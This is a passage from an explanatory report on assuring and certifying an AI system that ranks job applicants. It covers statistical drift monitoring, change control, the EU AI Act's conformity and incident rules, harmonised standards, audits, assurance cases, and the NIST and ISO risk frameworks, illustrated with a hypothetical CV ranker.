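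Developers also have to judge whether their tests are thorough enough. Programmers often measure how much of their code the tests run, but this is little help in judging how thoroughly a model has been tested, because nearly every input runs the same code. One alternative is combinatorial coverage, which measures how many combinations of a few features appear in the tests. A test set might include CVs with employment gaps and CVs with foreign degrees, but none with both. Levene and colleagues cite results in which combinatorial coverage correlated with test error. They also want test data that resemble real use and aren't near-copies of the training data.

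### The W-shaped process of Confiance.ai

Engineers of safety-critical systems often draw their work as a V. They go down the left side from general requirements to detailed design, then up the right side, testing each level against the requirements opposite it. For machine learning, Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners, joins two Vs into a W. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a January 2026 white paper from Thales, a founding member of the programme, explains the process.

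The first V takes place on the development computers. Engineers begin with requirements for the model and a description of its operational design domain, which is roughly the part of the operating envelope that the model covers. They define this domain from both the intended use and the data. If the ranker is for all office jobs but its training data contain almost no part-time posts, they have to collect more data or narrow the stated domain. The first V ends with a trained model that has met its requirements.

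That model then serves as the design specification for the second V, in which engineers install it on the computers where it will run. They repeat the earlier tests there and add others for speed and memory. A small difference in how two computers round numbers could swap the applicants ranked 2,000th and 2,001st, which would change which of the two a recruiter reads.

Ordinary software practice has no separate check between a trained model and the installed program, and it rarely sets written quality requirements for data. Thales adds runtime assurance, which consists of checks and fallbacks that operate while the system is in use. For example, if a CV-ranking system receives a CV in Portuguese, and Portuguese is outside the range of inputs it was designed for, the software could send the CV to a recruiter instead of scoring it.

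Thales says that going through the whole W for every update is infeasible because it takes too much time and money. Its example is tank-recognition software, which may start missing tanks overnight if the enemy covers them with vegetation. The company wants industry and certification authorities to research quicker methods that make the trade-off between safety and military objectives explicit. The W is therefore better suited to a model's first release than to frequent retraining. Thales reports no measurements of how many failures the W prevents.

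### A control chart for the ranker

Suppose recruiters check 400 sampled rankings a week and normally override 16 of them, or 4%. The number of overrides will vary from week to week even if the ranker stays the same. A control chart, which Walter Shewhart invented for telephone manufacturing in the 1920s, helps separate this ordinary variation from a real change.

If each ranking has the same probability p of an override, independently of the others, the weekly share has a standard deviation of

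σ = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 400) ≈ 0.98%

The usual limits are three standard deviations above and below the normal rate, which here are 6.9% and 1.1%. The company therefore investigates any week with 28 or more overrides. It also investigates any week with four or fewer, since the recruiters may have stopped checking properly. If the ranker hasn't changed, the company would have a false alarm only about once every five or six years.

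The chart is good at catching sudden, large changes but can miss gradual ones. Suppose the override rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a week and reaches 6% in week 10, perhaps because more applicants are using chatbots. Even at 6%, the expected number of overrides is only 24 a week, and the count has a 23% chance of reaching 28. There is about a 41% chance that the chart gives no alarm during the ten weeks.

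A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, does better because it adds up small excesses instead of judging each week alone. Let x be the number of overrides in week t. The company calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x − 18)

It subtracts 18, slightly more than the normal 16, so the sum tends to return to zero in ordinary weeks. It investigates when S exceeds 16, a threshold that gives false alarms about as rarely as the chart does. The counts below are invented but typical of such a drift.

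| Week | True override rate | Overrides out of 400 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 17 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.4% | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.6% | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.8% | 21 | 3 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 19 | 4 |
| 6 | 5.2% | 22 | 8 |
| 7 | 5.4% | 20 | 10 |
| 8 | 5.6% | 25 | 17 (alarm) |
| 9 | 5.8% | 23 | 22 |
| 10 | 6.0% | 24 | 28 |

The CUSUM gives an alarm in week 8, while the chart has still given none by week 10. Over many such drifts, the CUSUM would give an alarm about two weeks earlier than the chart on average.

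### Which assumptions AI data break

Both tests assume independent observations, and Pan and colleagues warn that data arriving in a stream often aren't independent. For example, applications for one vacancy arrive together, and a strict recruiter may check fifty in a row. If this dependence doubled the variance, as in Waymo's disengagement counts, the chart's upper limit would have to rise from 6.9% to 8.2%, and a drift to 6% would be even harder to notice.

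The normal override rate may not be constant either. New graduates with short CVs might apply every June and push the rate up, even though the ranker has not got worse. Recruiters may also override the ranker less often as they come to trust it, and the falling rate could hide a decline in its performance.

A more serious problem is that recruiters mostly check applications they would read anyway. They never see the 180 good applicants with employment gaps whom the ranker leaves out each month, so the override rate could stay at 4% for years. The company can look for such people in its monthly sample of 200 applications from below the cut. But that sample contains only about three good applications, and the count must reach nine to cross the three-sigma limit. If the ranker's omissions doubled from 300 to 600 a month, the company would wait more than four months, on average, for an alarm.

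Pan and colleagues also suggest monitoring inputs, such as the mix of CV layouts or the language of the letters. This gives an early warning without anyone judging the rankings. However, the inputs can change without making the rankings worse, and a company that retrained its model after every such change would take on the risks of retraining without any benefit.

### Retraining as a repair

After an alarm, engineers can use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) to find out what went wrong and whether the fix worked. The steps are much the same as those of the corrective action that a quality management system requires, but engineers also record exposure and software versions so that they can calculate failure rates. A report on the dropped CV pages would list the file reader's version, the number of applications it had processed, the cause, the severity and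 the repair. Pan and colleagues would then compare the failure rate before and after the repair.

If repairs work, failures become rarer as use accumulates, which engineers call reliability growth. One common model gives the expected number of failures after n uses as

N(n) = a × n^b

If b is 1, the failure rate is constant. If b is 0.5, four times as much use produces only twice as many failures, and the current failure rate per use halves. Mishra and colleagues regard AI systems as "better than new" repairable systems, because developers intend each version to outperform the one before.

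Retraining doesn't always have that result, because it can change every applicant's score. Suppose the company retrains its ranker on labels from a new panel to fix the problem with employment gaps, then runs both versions on the same month of applications.

| Group | Panel's choices | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | 300 | 180 | 27 |
| Foreign degree | 150 | 10 | 70 |
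| Everyone else | 1,550 | 110 | 93 |
| All | 2,000 | 300 | 190 |

The new version misses 9.5% of the panel's choices overall and 9% of those with gaps, so it meets both limits. It would look like a clear success on a reliability growth curve, even though it misses 47% of the people with foreign degrees, up from 7%. Perhaps the people who wrote the new labels found those degrees hard to judge. Nobody had set a limit for this group because the old version treated it well.

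The company can catch this before release by listing every applicant whom the old version found and the new one misses. The comparison is exact because engineers can run both versions on the same month of applicants. The list has at least 60 applicants, most of them with foreign degrees, so the quality manager should refuse the release and add a limit for foreign degrees.

### When old evidence expires

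Change control is the procedure a company uses to decide what to retest when its AI system changes. Pan and colleagues hold that developers should document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest the parts it affects, because evidence from the previous configuration may no longer be valid. How much of that evidence remains valid depends on the change.

| Change to the ranker | Evidence that survives | What to repeat |
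|---|---|---|
| Move to a new server | Panel comparison, if stored applications get identical scores | Speed and outage tests |
| New version of the file reader | Panel comparison, if the extracted text is identical | Page test on 500 CVs |
| Retrained model | File reader tests | Panel comparison for every group |
| Applications from a new job site | Results for the old sources | All tests, on applications from the new site |
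| Recruiters read the top twentieth instead of the top tenth | The scores themselves | Estimates of who loses a chance |

Like the last change, a change to a prompt is easy to overlook because it leaves the software untouched. Suppose the company rents a language model and gives it written instructions for summarising each CV before the ranker scores it. If someone adds a request to "mention how continuous the work history is", every summary may change, and the addition could bring back the bias against employment gaps. A procedure that covered only software releases wouldn't require anyone to test the new prompt.

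### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a system is substantially modified. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

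The hiring company might therefore plan to retrain its model every quarter on new labels, with the same inputs and limits. Using the ranker to choose employees for redundancy would clearly fall outside that plan, because it changes the ranker's purpose. A vague plan is harder to judge. If the company wrote that it "may retrain the model on any suitable data", it could argue that it had foreseen almost any change. The EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 study by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

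A customer can also become responsible for a system by changing it. datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that anyone who substantially modifies a system may take on the provider's obligations. If the hiring company sold its ranker to a bank, and the bank retrained it on the bank's own staff records, the bank might have to assess the ranker as if it had built it.

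The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives companies an incentive not to fix older systems. Most high-risk systems already in service when the rules start to apply (2 December 2027 for hiring) come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A company with a biased system for ranking job applicants could therefore stay outside the Act by leaving the system alone, whereas a thorough repair might bring it under the Act. Discrimination law would still apply in either case.

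### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the same idea for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

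An early example is Caption Guidance, software that shows a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of such a plan for future modifications. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

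Such a plan for the ranker could allow four retrainings a year with no new types of input. Each version would have to miss at most 10% of the panel's choices, and no listed group could do more than two percentage points worse than before. The retrained version in the table above would fail on foreign degrees, but only if the plan listed them.

One clear advantage of the American arrangement over the European one is that FDA officials examine the plan before the manufacturer relies on it. In the EU, the provider of a hiring system generally carries out the initial assessment itself, so no outsider has to read the plan.

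### Monitoring and incident reports after release

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies. For the ranker, the data could include overrides, page counts and complaints. If the company sold the ranker to others, it would depend on its customers for much of this data, and customers who never read below the cut could not report what the ranker had wrongly left out.

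Providers must include a written monitoring plan in their technical documentation. The European Commission was going to impose a common template, but under the 2026 amendments it must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Union says this gives providers more flexibility, but companies that measure different things can't easily compare their results.

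The European Union's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the law firm Jones Walker, providers have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report most other incidents. The European Commission opened a consultation on how to apply these rules in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

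A bias against employment gaps could be reportable if it amounted to unlawful sex discrimination. But the reporting period doesn't begin until someone is aware of an incident. The company could go years without filing a report because it never compared applicants with and without gaps, so an absence of reports is weak evidence that a system is safe.

Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This can conflict with an engineer's instinct to repair the fault at once, but a quick retraining could remove the evidence along with the fault. The company should therefore keep an exact copy of the faulty version, with its data and settings, and stop relying on that version while investigators work.

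According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but left the start dates of Articles 72 and 73 unchanged, so on paper the duties to monitor and report already apply. It's hard to say whom these duties bind for now, because the rules for deciding which hiring systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

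### When a supplier changes the model without notice

Version control only works if a version with the same name behaves in the same way. The hiring company can ensure this for a model on its own server, but not for the language model it rents to summarise CVs. The supplier might replace that model while the company's code, prompt and version number all stay the same. Thales favours selling AI as a service partly because developers can update it without disrupting the customer's work, but an unnoticed update is a problem for a customer who has to vouch for the ranker.

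The legal definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on who made the change, so the company might need a new assessment without knowing it. Article 25(4) of the AI Act helps somewhat by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs in order to comply, and the 2026 amendments allow authorities to fine those who break this rule. The company should use the agreement to require advance notice of changes and access to a fixed version.

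It also needs a way to detect changes that the supplier doesn't announce. Each night, it could send the same 500 stored CVs through the rented model and the ranker, then compare the ranks with those from the day of release. Language models often summarize the same text differently from one run to the next, so engineers would first have to measure how much the ranks vary when nothing has changed.

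If an update damaged a random 1% of summaries, this test would include at least one damaged summary more than 99% of the time. If it damaged only one in 1,000, the chance would be 39%, and repeating the test on the same CVs the next night would barely raise it. The company should therefore replace some of the CVs regularly and include extra ones from people with employment gaps or foreign degrees.

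Even a test that detects a change does so only after the supplier has made it. At 20,000 applications a month, about 670 would have gone through the altered model in a day. The company can protect those applicants by holding back each day's rankings until the night's test has passed. This doesn't help if the supplier withdraws the old version altogether. The company would then have to repeat the panel comparison with the replacement, on the supplier's timetable, or take the summaries out of its ranker.

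## How is conformity checked, and what does a certificate show?

The hiring company may have good test results and careful records, but outsiders have no reason yet to trust them. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Its value depends on who checks, what they examine, and how demanding the requirements are.

### Who checks, and what they check

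In a first-party assessment, the company checks its own ranker. It knows the system better than anyone else, but it also wants the ranker to pass. In a second-party assessment, a customer checks it. For example, a bank considering buying the ranker could try it on last year's applications. The bank would look mainly for problems that cost it money, so it might notice outages sooner than lost applicants. A third-party assessor is independent of both supplier and customer. A certificate is a third-party assessor's written statement that something meets the requirements.

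Outsiders usually find a third-party assessment more credible, although the company being assessed normally chooses and pays the assessor. Applicants neither choose nor pay the assessor, and they rarely see the report.

Certificates also differ in what they cover.

| What the assessor certifies | What a pass attests | What it doesn't attest |
|---|---|---|
| A product, such as one version of the ranker | This version met the listed requirements in the assessor's tests | That the next version would pass, or that the list includes every serious harm |
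| A process, such as the company's way of labelling data and retraining | The company followed the specified method in the cases the assessor looked at | That any particular model made this way is good |
| A management system | The company has working procedures for setting objectives, auditing and correcting faults | That any of its models is accurate or fair |

A management system certificate is the easiest to misread. A customer who read "our AI is certified" in an advertisement would probably think someone had tested the ranker, but the certificate doesn't show that. The usual certificate, under ISO/IEC 42001, also wouldn't establish compliance with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the Act requires.

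Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a company made 60 changes to its software last year and skipped a required test for six of them. An auditor who picks ten changes at random has a 32% chance of seeing none of the six, so a company that skips the test one time in ten could still get a clean report.

### Risk management under Article 9

Hiring systems are on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A provider can argue that its system poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow task, such as sorting files by date, but the provider must then document its reasoning and register the system. A system that ranks job applicants can't use this exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and scoring applicants on their suitability for a job is profiling.

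Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate them for the intended use and foreseeable misuse, add any risks that monitoring reveals after release, and take measures against them. The FMEA and risk register from earlier sections would supply much of the information needed.

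The Act also sets the order of the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. For the employment gaps, the company would have to try retraining the model on better labels before relying on recruiters to read extra applications. A warning in the manual that "the ranker may undervalue career breaks" wouldn't be enough if the company could have fixed the model.

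The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, and the residual risk must be "judged acceptable". The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. The provider makes this judgement first, so the hiring company itself decides whether 50 lost chances a month are acceptable, although an authority may later disagree.

### The company as its own assessor

The rest of the procedure has five steps.

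1. The company writes the technical documentation, which describes the ranker's purpose, design, training data, tests, risk management and human oversight. It keeps this file for ten years.
2. It carries out the assessment, by a procedure that the Act calls internal control. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its own documentation to see whether the ranker meets the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring match what it wrote.
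3. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the ranker's compliance.
4. It adds the CE marking, the two letters that also appear on toys and kettles. For software, the marking can be digital.
5. It registers itself and the ranker in an EU database.

Nobody outside the company has to examine the ranker at any point. Some other products need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. But among the uses on the Act's high-risk list, notified bodies currently assess only biometric systems, such as face recognition, as the European Union confirms in its 2026 amendments.

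The CE marking on a hiring system therefore shows that the provider has declared it compliant. The declaration still has some value. Authorities can demand the documentation, and fines for breaking the provider's obligations go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A manager who has to sign the declaration may well read the test report first. But the outside check happens after release, if at all, and by then the system may have rejected good applicants for years.

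These rules apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling copies of the same type and model without any assessment, as long as the design doesn't change. A provider that launched a hiring ranker in November 2027 could therefore still be selling it to new private customers in 2032. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by 2 August 2030.

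### The presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard can make the company's self-assessment easier to defend. Once the European Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a product that follows it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the Commission, public authorities then have the burden of proving that the product does not conform.

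Suppose an inspector suspects that the ranker isn't accurate enough. If there is no cited standard on accuracy, the company has to justify its test, its panel and its limit of 10%. If there is one and the company followed it, the inspector has to show that the ranker breaks the law anyway.

Each of these standards has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, warn that a vague match weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely. They also argue that a general AI standard can't set meaningful performance limits, because a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would set the limits in a separate profile for each sector. If nobody writes a profile for recruitment, the presumption will mostly cover the company's method of choosing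 a limit.

### What the citation of EN 18286 covers

The Commission has so far cited only one of these standards, EN 18286, the European quality management standard for AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, the citation is in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and took effect on 14 October.

The effect of the citation is less clear. Article 40(1) of the Act grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which cover matters such as risk management, data and accuracy. The duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, in Section 3. When the European Commission requested the standards, it also described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. On a literal reading, a company that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption that it complies with Article 17, and a Commission decision can't extend the presumption beyond the limits set by the Act.

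Official descriptions don't usually mention this problem. CEN-CENELEC promote the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity, especially with Article 17. The European Parliament's research service writes that the presumption covers the corresponding "requirements and obligations". The July amendments provide some support for this broader reading. They require the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together, and in that context they refer to a presumption for both Sections 2 and 3. But the legislators did not change Article 40(1), the obvious place to settle the matter.

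The literal reading seems stronger, though an authority would probably still treat compliance with EN 18286 as good evidence. In either case, a company that relied on EN 18286 alone would have no presumption that the ranker is accurate enough.

### The standards still missing

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Its first request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament. In October 2026 every standard except EN 18286 was still in development. CEN's text on logging, prEN 18229-1, was a draft in July. There have also been complaints that the process is secretive, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for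 AI* (2026) asks the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more openly.

The most important missing standard for the ranker is prEN 18228 on risk management, which would support Article 9. The draft has been out for public comment. The committee still has to address the comments and put a final text to a vote, and the Commission then has to review that text before citing it. EN 18286 took about a year to get from its public draft to its citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite prEN 18228 in the autumn of 2027, weeks before the rules for hiring systems begin to apply.

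Because the draft sets no acceptable levels of risk, the citation would also let a company with lenient criteria claim a presumption that its risk management complies with the law. An inspector would then have to prove that the criteria were too lenient.

The lack of standards restricts some manufacturers more than the hiring company. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own products if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the European Union's amendments, a manufacturer with high-risk AI in its product can do this only if it has also applied standards, or substitute rules issued by the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements in Section 2. Until those exist, it needs an outside assessor. The hiring company can assess its own system whether or not the standards exist, so software that screens job applications gets less outside scrutiny than some physical products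 do.

### Checklists and trial audits

Until the standards arrive, companies can assess AI systems with schemes from researchers and inspection firms. The *AI Assessment Catalog*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, applies the criteria-based method that Schmitz and colleagues recommend. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor first decides how much protection the application needs in each dimension. The ranker, for example, would need a great deal of protection for fairness and almost none for physical safety.

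The developers document the measures they took for the data, the model, the surrounding software and the way people use the system. The assessor also looks for conflicts between dimensions. For example, the company needs to know which applicants are disabled to check whether the ranker treats them fairly, but data protection law restricts the collection of health data. The AI Act now allows providers to process such data to detect bias if no alternative, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

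Oxford's capAI, which Luciano Floridi, Matthias Holweg and colleagues published in 2022, is closer to the Act's own procedure. A company using it completes an internal review protocol, which it keeps private, covering design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. The company also fills in a summary datasheet for the EU database and can publish a scorecard for customers and the public. capAI is based on the Commission's 2021 proposal, so a company using it today would have to check each item against the final law.

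Both schemes help a company notice what it has forgotten to examine. Neither sets a maximum omission rate for the ranker, and a company that uses them on its own is still assessing its own work.

The Austrian inspection company TÜV Austria audits machine learning systems using a catalogue it has developed with researchers since 2019. Its auditors want a precise definition of the inputs for which the system is meant to work, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and tests on independent random samples from those inputs. In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (2025), TÜV Austria lists the problems its auditors commonly found. Developers had defined the intended inputs badly, neglected bias, lacked controls for drift, or let information from the test data leak into training.

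Leakage can make a failing system pass. Suppose many people apply to the company more than once, so that some applicants appear in both the training data and the test. The ranker misses 15% of the panel's choices among new applicants but only 5% among those in the training data. If half the people in the test are repeats, the measured rate is 10%, which just meets the limit, and an auditor who read only the test report would have no reason to object.

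The list is useful because developers could have found these faults themselves and evidently didn't. It doesn't give the share of systems with each fault, and TÜV Austria sells this kind of audit.

Passing an audit may show only that a product met one narrow requirement, as happened with a hiring product from the American company pymetrics. The product scored job applicants on how they played computer games. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers from Northeastern University examined its code and data to check whether the company properly enforced the four-fifths rule. Under this American guideline, the selection rate of each sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The product passed, but the auditors didn't check whether people who did well at the games also did well at the job, and the rule doesn't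 cover groups such as people with employment gaps. pymetrics also paid for the audit, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

### Arguing that one claim is true

A pile of test reports doesn't explain why anyone should believe that a system is acceptable. An assurance case supplies the reasoning. Its writers state a claim, give the argument for it, point to the evidence, and say what risk remains. The hiring company might make this claim about its retrained ranker:

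*For English-language applications for office jobs, the ranker misses at most 10% of the panel's choices who have an employment gap.*

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's choices are a fair standard | A second panel agreed with 90% of a sample | Both panels may undervalue the same people |
| The test applicants were new to the model | A search for their names in the training data | Some may have changed their names |
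| The company installed the version it tested | Identical ranks on the development computer and the server | The supplier may alter the rented language model |
| The ranker misses at most 10% | It missed 27 of 300, or 9% | 300 people may be too few |

The last step is the weakest because, with 27 omissions out of 300, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 13%. A ranker with a true omission rate of 12% would do at least this well in about one month out of 15. So the retrained ranker met its limit in the test, but the company can't yet claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%.

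The company could collect more evidence, but if the rate stayed at 9%, it would need over 3,000 such applicants, which would take more than ten months of panels. It could also improve the ranker, or weaken the claim to "at most 13%" and ask its managers whether they accept a residual risk of up to 39 lost chances a month. Writing the case in this form forces the company to choose, but even a well-supported claim covers only what it mentions. The same version of the ranker missed 47% of the applicants with foreign degrees whom the panel chose, and a reader could not learn that from this argument.

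The main danger is that the company's staff start with the conclusion. They write the case because the company wants to release the ranker, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. This has happened with far more dangerous systems. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had been fatally undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

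The company can reduce this danger by writing down, before the test, which results would refute the claim. It can also assign someone outside the project to argue against release. Bisconti and Galisai recommend adversarial testing by teams independent of the developers, and a standard template that would make it easier for assessors to challenge the logic of a case. They want providers to update the case whenever they retrain the model or its operating conditions change.

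### When the same test gives different results

An assessor should be able to repeat the company's tests and get the same result. But "the same result" is hard to define if the rented language model's summaries, and therefore the ranks, vary from one run to the next.

In their February 2026 proposal for checks under EU standards, Bisconti and Galisai define reproducibility as measured properties staying stable under controlled variation, which does not require identical output. The provider first measures a baseline with fixed software versions and fixed random seeds, the numbers a program uses to generate its random choices. It then varies the conditions to resemble real use and reports how much the results change, with confidence intervals. It also gives assessors a packaged copy of the test environment so they can run everything themselves.

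For the ranker, the results might look like this.

| Condition | Share of the panel's choices missed |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.5% |
| Five runs with different seeds | 9.2% to 9.9% |
| Different hardware | 9.6% |
| CVs in a new template | 12.1% |

An assessor who required identical ranks would reject the ranker after the runs with different seeds, although the omission rate hardly changed. Under the proposal, the ranker passes those runs but fails on the new template, so the company would have to repair the ranker or exclude that template from the operating envelope.

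This definition is sensible, but a stable average can hide unstable treatment of individuals. Two runs might each miss 190 people, with only 150 people missed by both. A recruiter would then read the applications of the other 80 in one run but not the other, so their chances would depend on a random seed. An assessor who cares about applicants should therefore also measure how often a person's result changes between runs.

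Bisconti and Galisai also want providers to publish a list of the functions and interactions they haven't tested, with a schedule for testing them. They report no trial of the scheme on a real system, so it isn't known how much it would cost or whether two laboratories would agree.

### Who may audit

Someone also has to check that the assessors are competent. ISO/IEC 42006, which the two standards organisations published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers of management systems, including what auditors need to know about AI. National accreditation bodies can check the certifiers against these requirements. But the standard concerns audits of management systems, so an auditor who meets it may be well qualified to examine the hiring company's procedures and still have no experience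 of testing a ranker.

Notified bodies need a separate designation under the AI Act. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028. Each body may assess only the types of system that its designation covers, which the European Union's amendments list by code. The list includes codes for systems that process text and for AI agents, but none for hiring. The company can pay a certifier to examine its ranker voluntarily, but it would still have to assess the ranker and sign the declaration itself.

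## How do the NIST and ISO frameworks differ from the engineering proposals?

So far, the hiring company's engineers have tested the ranker, repaired it and kept records of each version. The best-known official frameworks, from NIST and ISO, start with the organisation rather than the AI system. They describe how managers should make decisions about AI risk but leave most of those decisions to the managers.

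### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, about a year and a half after Hutchins sent in his comments. It is free, voluntary and suitable for organisations of any size. Levene and colleagues built the risk layer of their life cycle on the framework and describe its four functions.

- **Govern** covers how the organisation handles risk in general, including policies, responsibilities and training.
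- **Map** establishes the context of a particular AI system, so that people know which risks to look for.
- **Measure** uses that information, together with tests and other tools, to analyse and monitor the risks.
- **Manage** sets priorities among the risks and assigns resources to them.

NIST divides each function into numbered outcomes. Under Measure 2.11, for example, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. NIST doesn't say which fairness measure to use or what result is good enough.

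NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which is close to the meaning used in product safety. It counts harm to people and the environment as well as to the organisation. The main difference from product safety law is that NIST expressly declines to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

Organisations adapt the framework by writing profiles. The hiring company's current profile might record that it measures the ranker's overall omission rate, and its target profile might add a separate rate for each group. The differences between the two profiles are the work the company still has to do. NIST also published a profile for generative AI in July 2024.

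In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing the NIST framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That could alter outcomes such as Map 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. Pan and colleagues still used the 2023 version in 2026.

They also describe a draft NIST method called TEVV-Athlon, which has four stages. For the ranker, the stages might go like this.

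1. The company states its objective, which is to find out whether the ranker overlooks good applicants with employment gaps.
2. It constructs an evaluation for that context, by having a panel of recruiters read a month of real applications.
3. It applies the measurement and finds that the ranker misses 180 of the 300 applicants with gaps whom the panel chose.
4. It questions the evidence. Another panel might have chosen different people, or the month might have been unusual.

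This brings NIST closer to engineering, because it helps people design a test as well as telling them to have one. But the company still has to decide what omission rate is acceptable.

### ISO 31000 and its guidance for AI

ISO 31000 is a guideline for any organisation and any kind of risk. Managers first define the scope of the exercise and the criteria for judging risks. They then identify the risks, analyse their likelihood and consequences, compare them with the criteria, and treat those that are too high. They consult the people concerned throughout, and keep monitoring and recording the results. ISO doesn't intend the guideline for certification.

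Since ISO 31000 measures risk against objectives, the answer depends heavily on those objectives. Suppose the hiring company cares only about cost. Its lawyers estimate a 2% chance each year of a discrimination suit costing €500,000, which is an expected loss of €10,000 a year. Retraining the ranker would cost €60,000, so even if it removed the legal risk entirely, it would take six years to pay for itself. The managers would probably accept the risk.

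If fair treatment is also an objective, retraining looks cheap, at about €33 for each person helped in the first year alone. It would reduce the number of good applicants with gaps whom the ranker misses from 180 a month to 27, giving 1,836 more people a year a chance. ISO 31000 is compatible with either retraining the ranker or leaving it as it is.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies this process to AI. It follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice about AI, including lists of common sources of risk and of possible objectives, such as fairness and privacy. A manager who had thought only about cost would come across fairness in the list, but could still decide not to make it an objective, because ISO/IEC 23894 is also guidance.

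### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, so a company can be certified against it. The system follows the same plan-do-check-act cycle as ISO 9001.

In the risk assessment, the company identifies what could prevent it from meeting its AI objectives and considers the consequences for itself, individuals and society. In the risk treatment, it chooses controls. In the impact assessment, it examines what the system could do to individuals, groups and society, whether or not the company would also be harmed. Schmitz and colleagues highlighted the impact assessment when they examined an early draft of the standard, because other management system standards had no similar requirement.

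Annex A lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, suppliers and ways for staff to report concerns. The company compares its controls with this list and writes a statement of applicability that explains why it included or left out each one. Annex B explains how to carry out the controls.

The ranker's impact assessment should identify the 2,160 lost chances a year that the €10,000 estimate did not show. The company must consider this result in its risk assessment. But its own managers approve the treatment plan and the residual risk, so they could record the lost chances and keep the model.

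### The employment gaps under NIST and ISO

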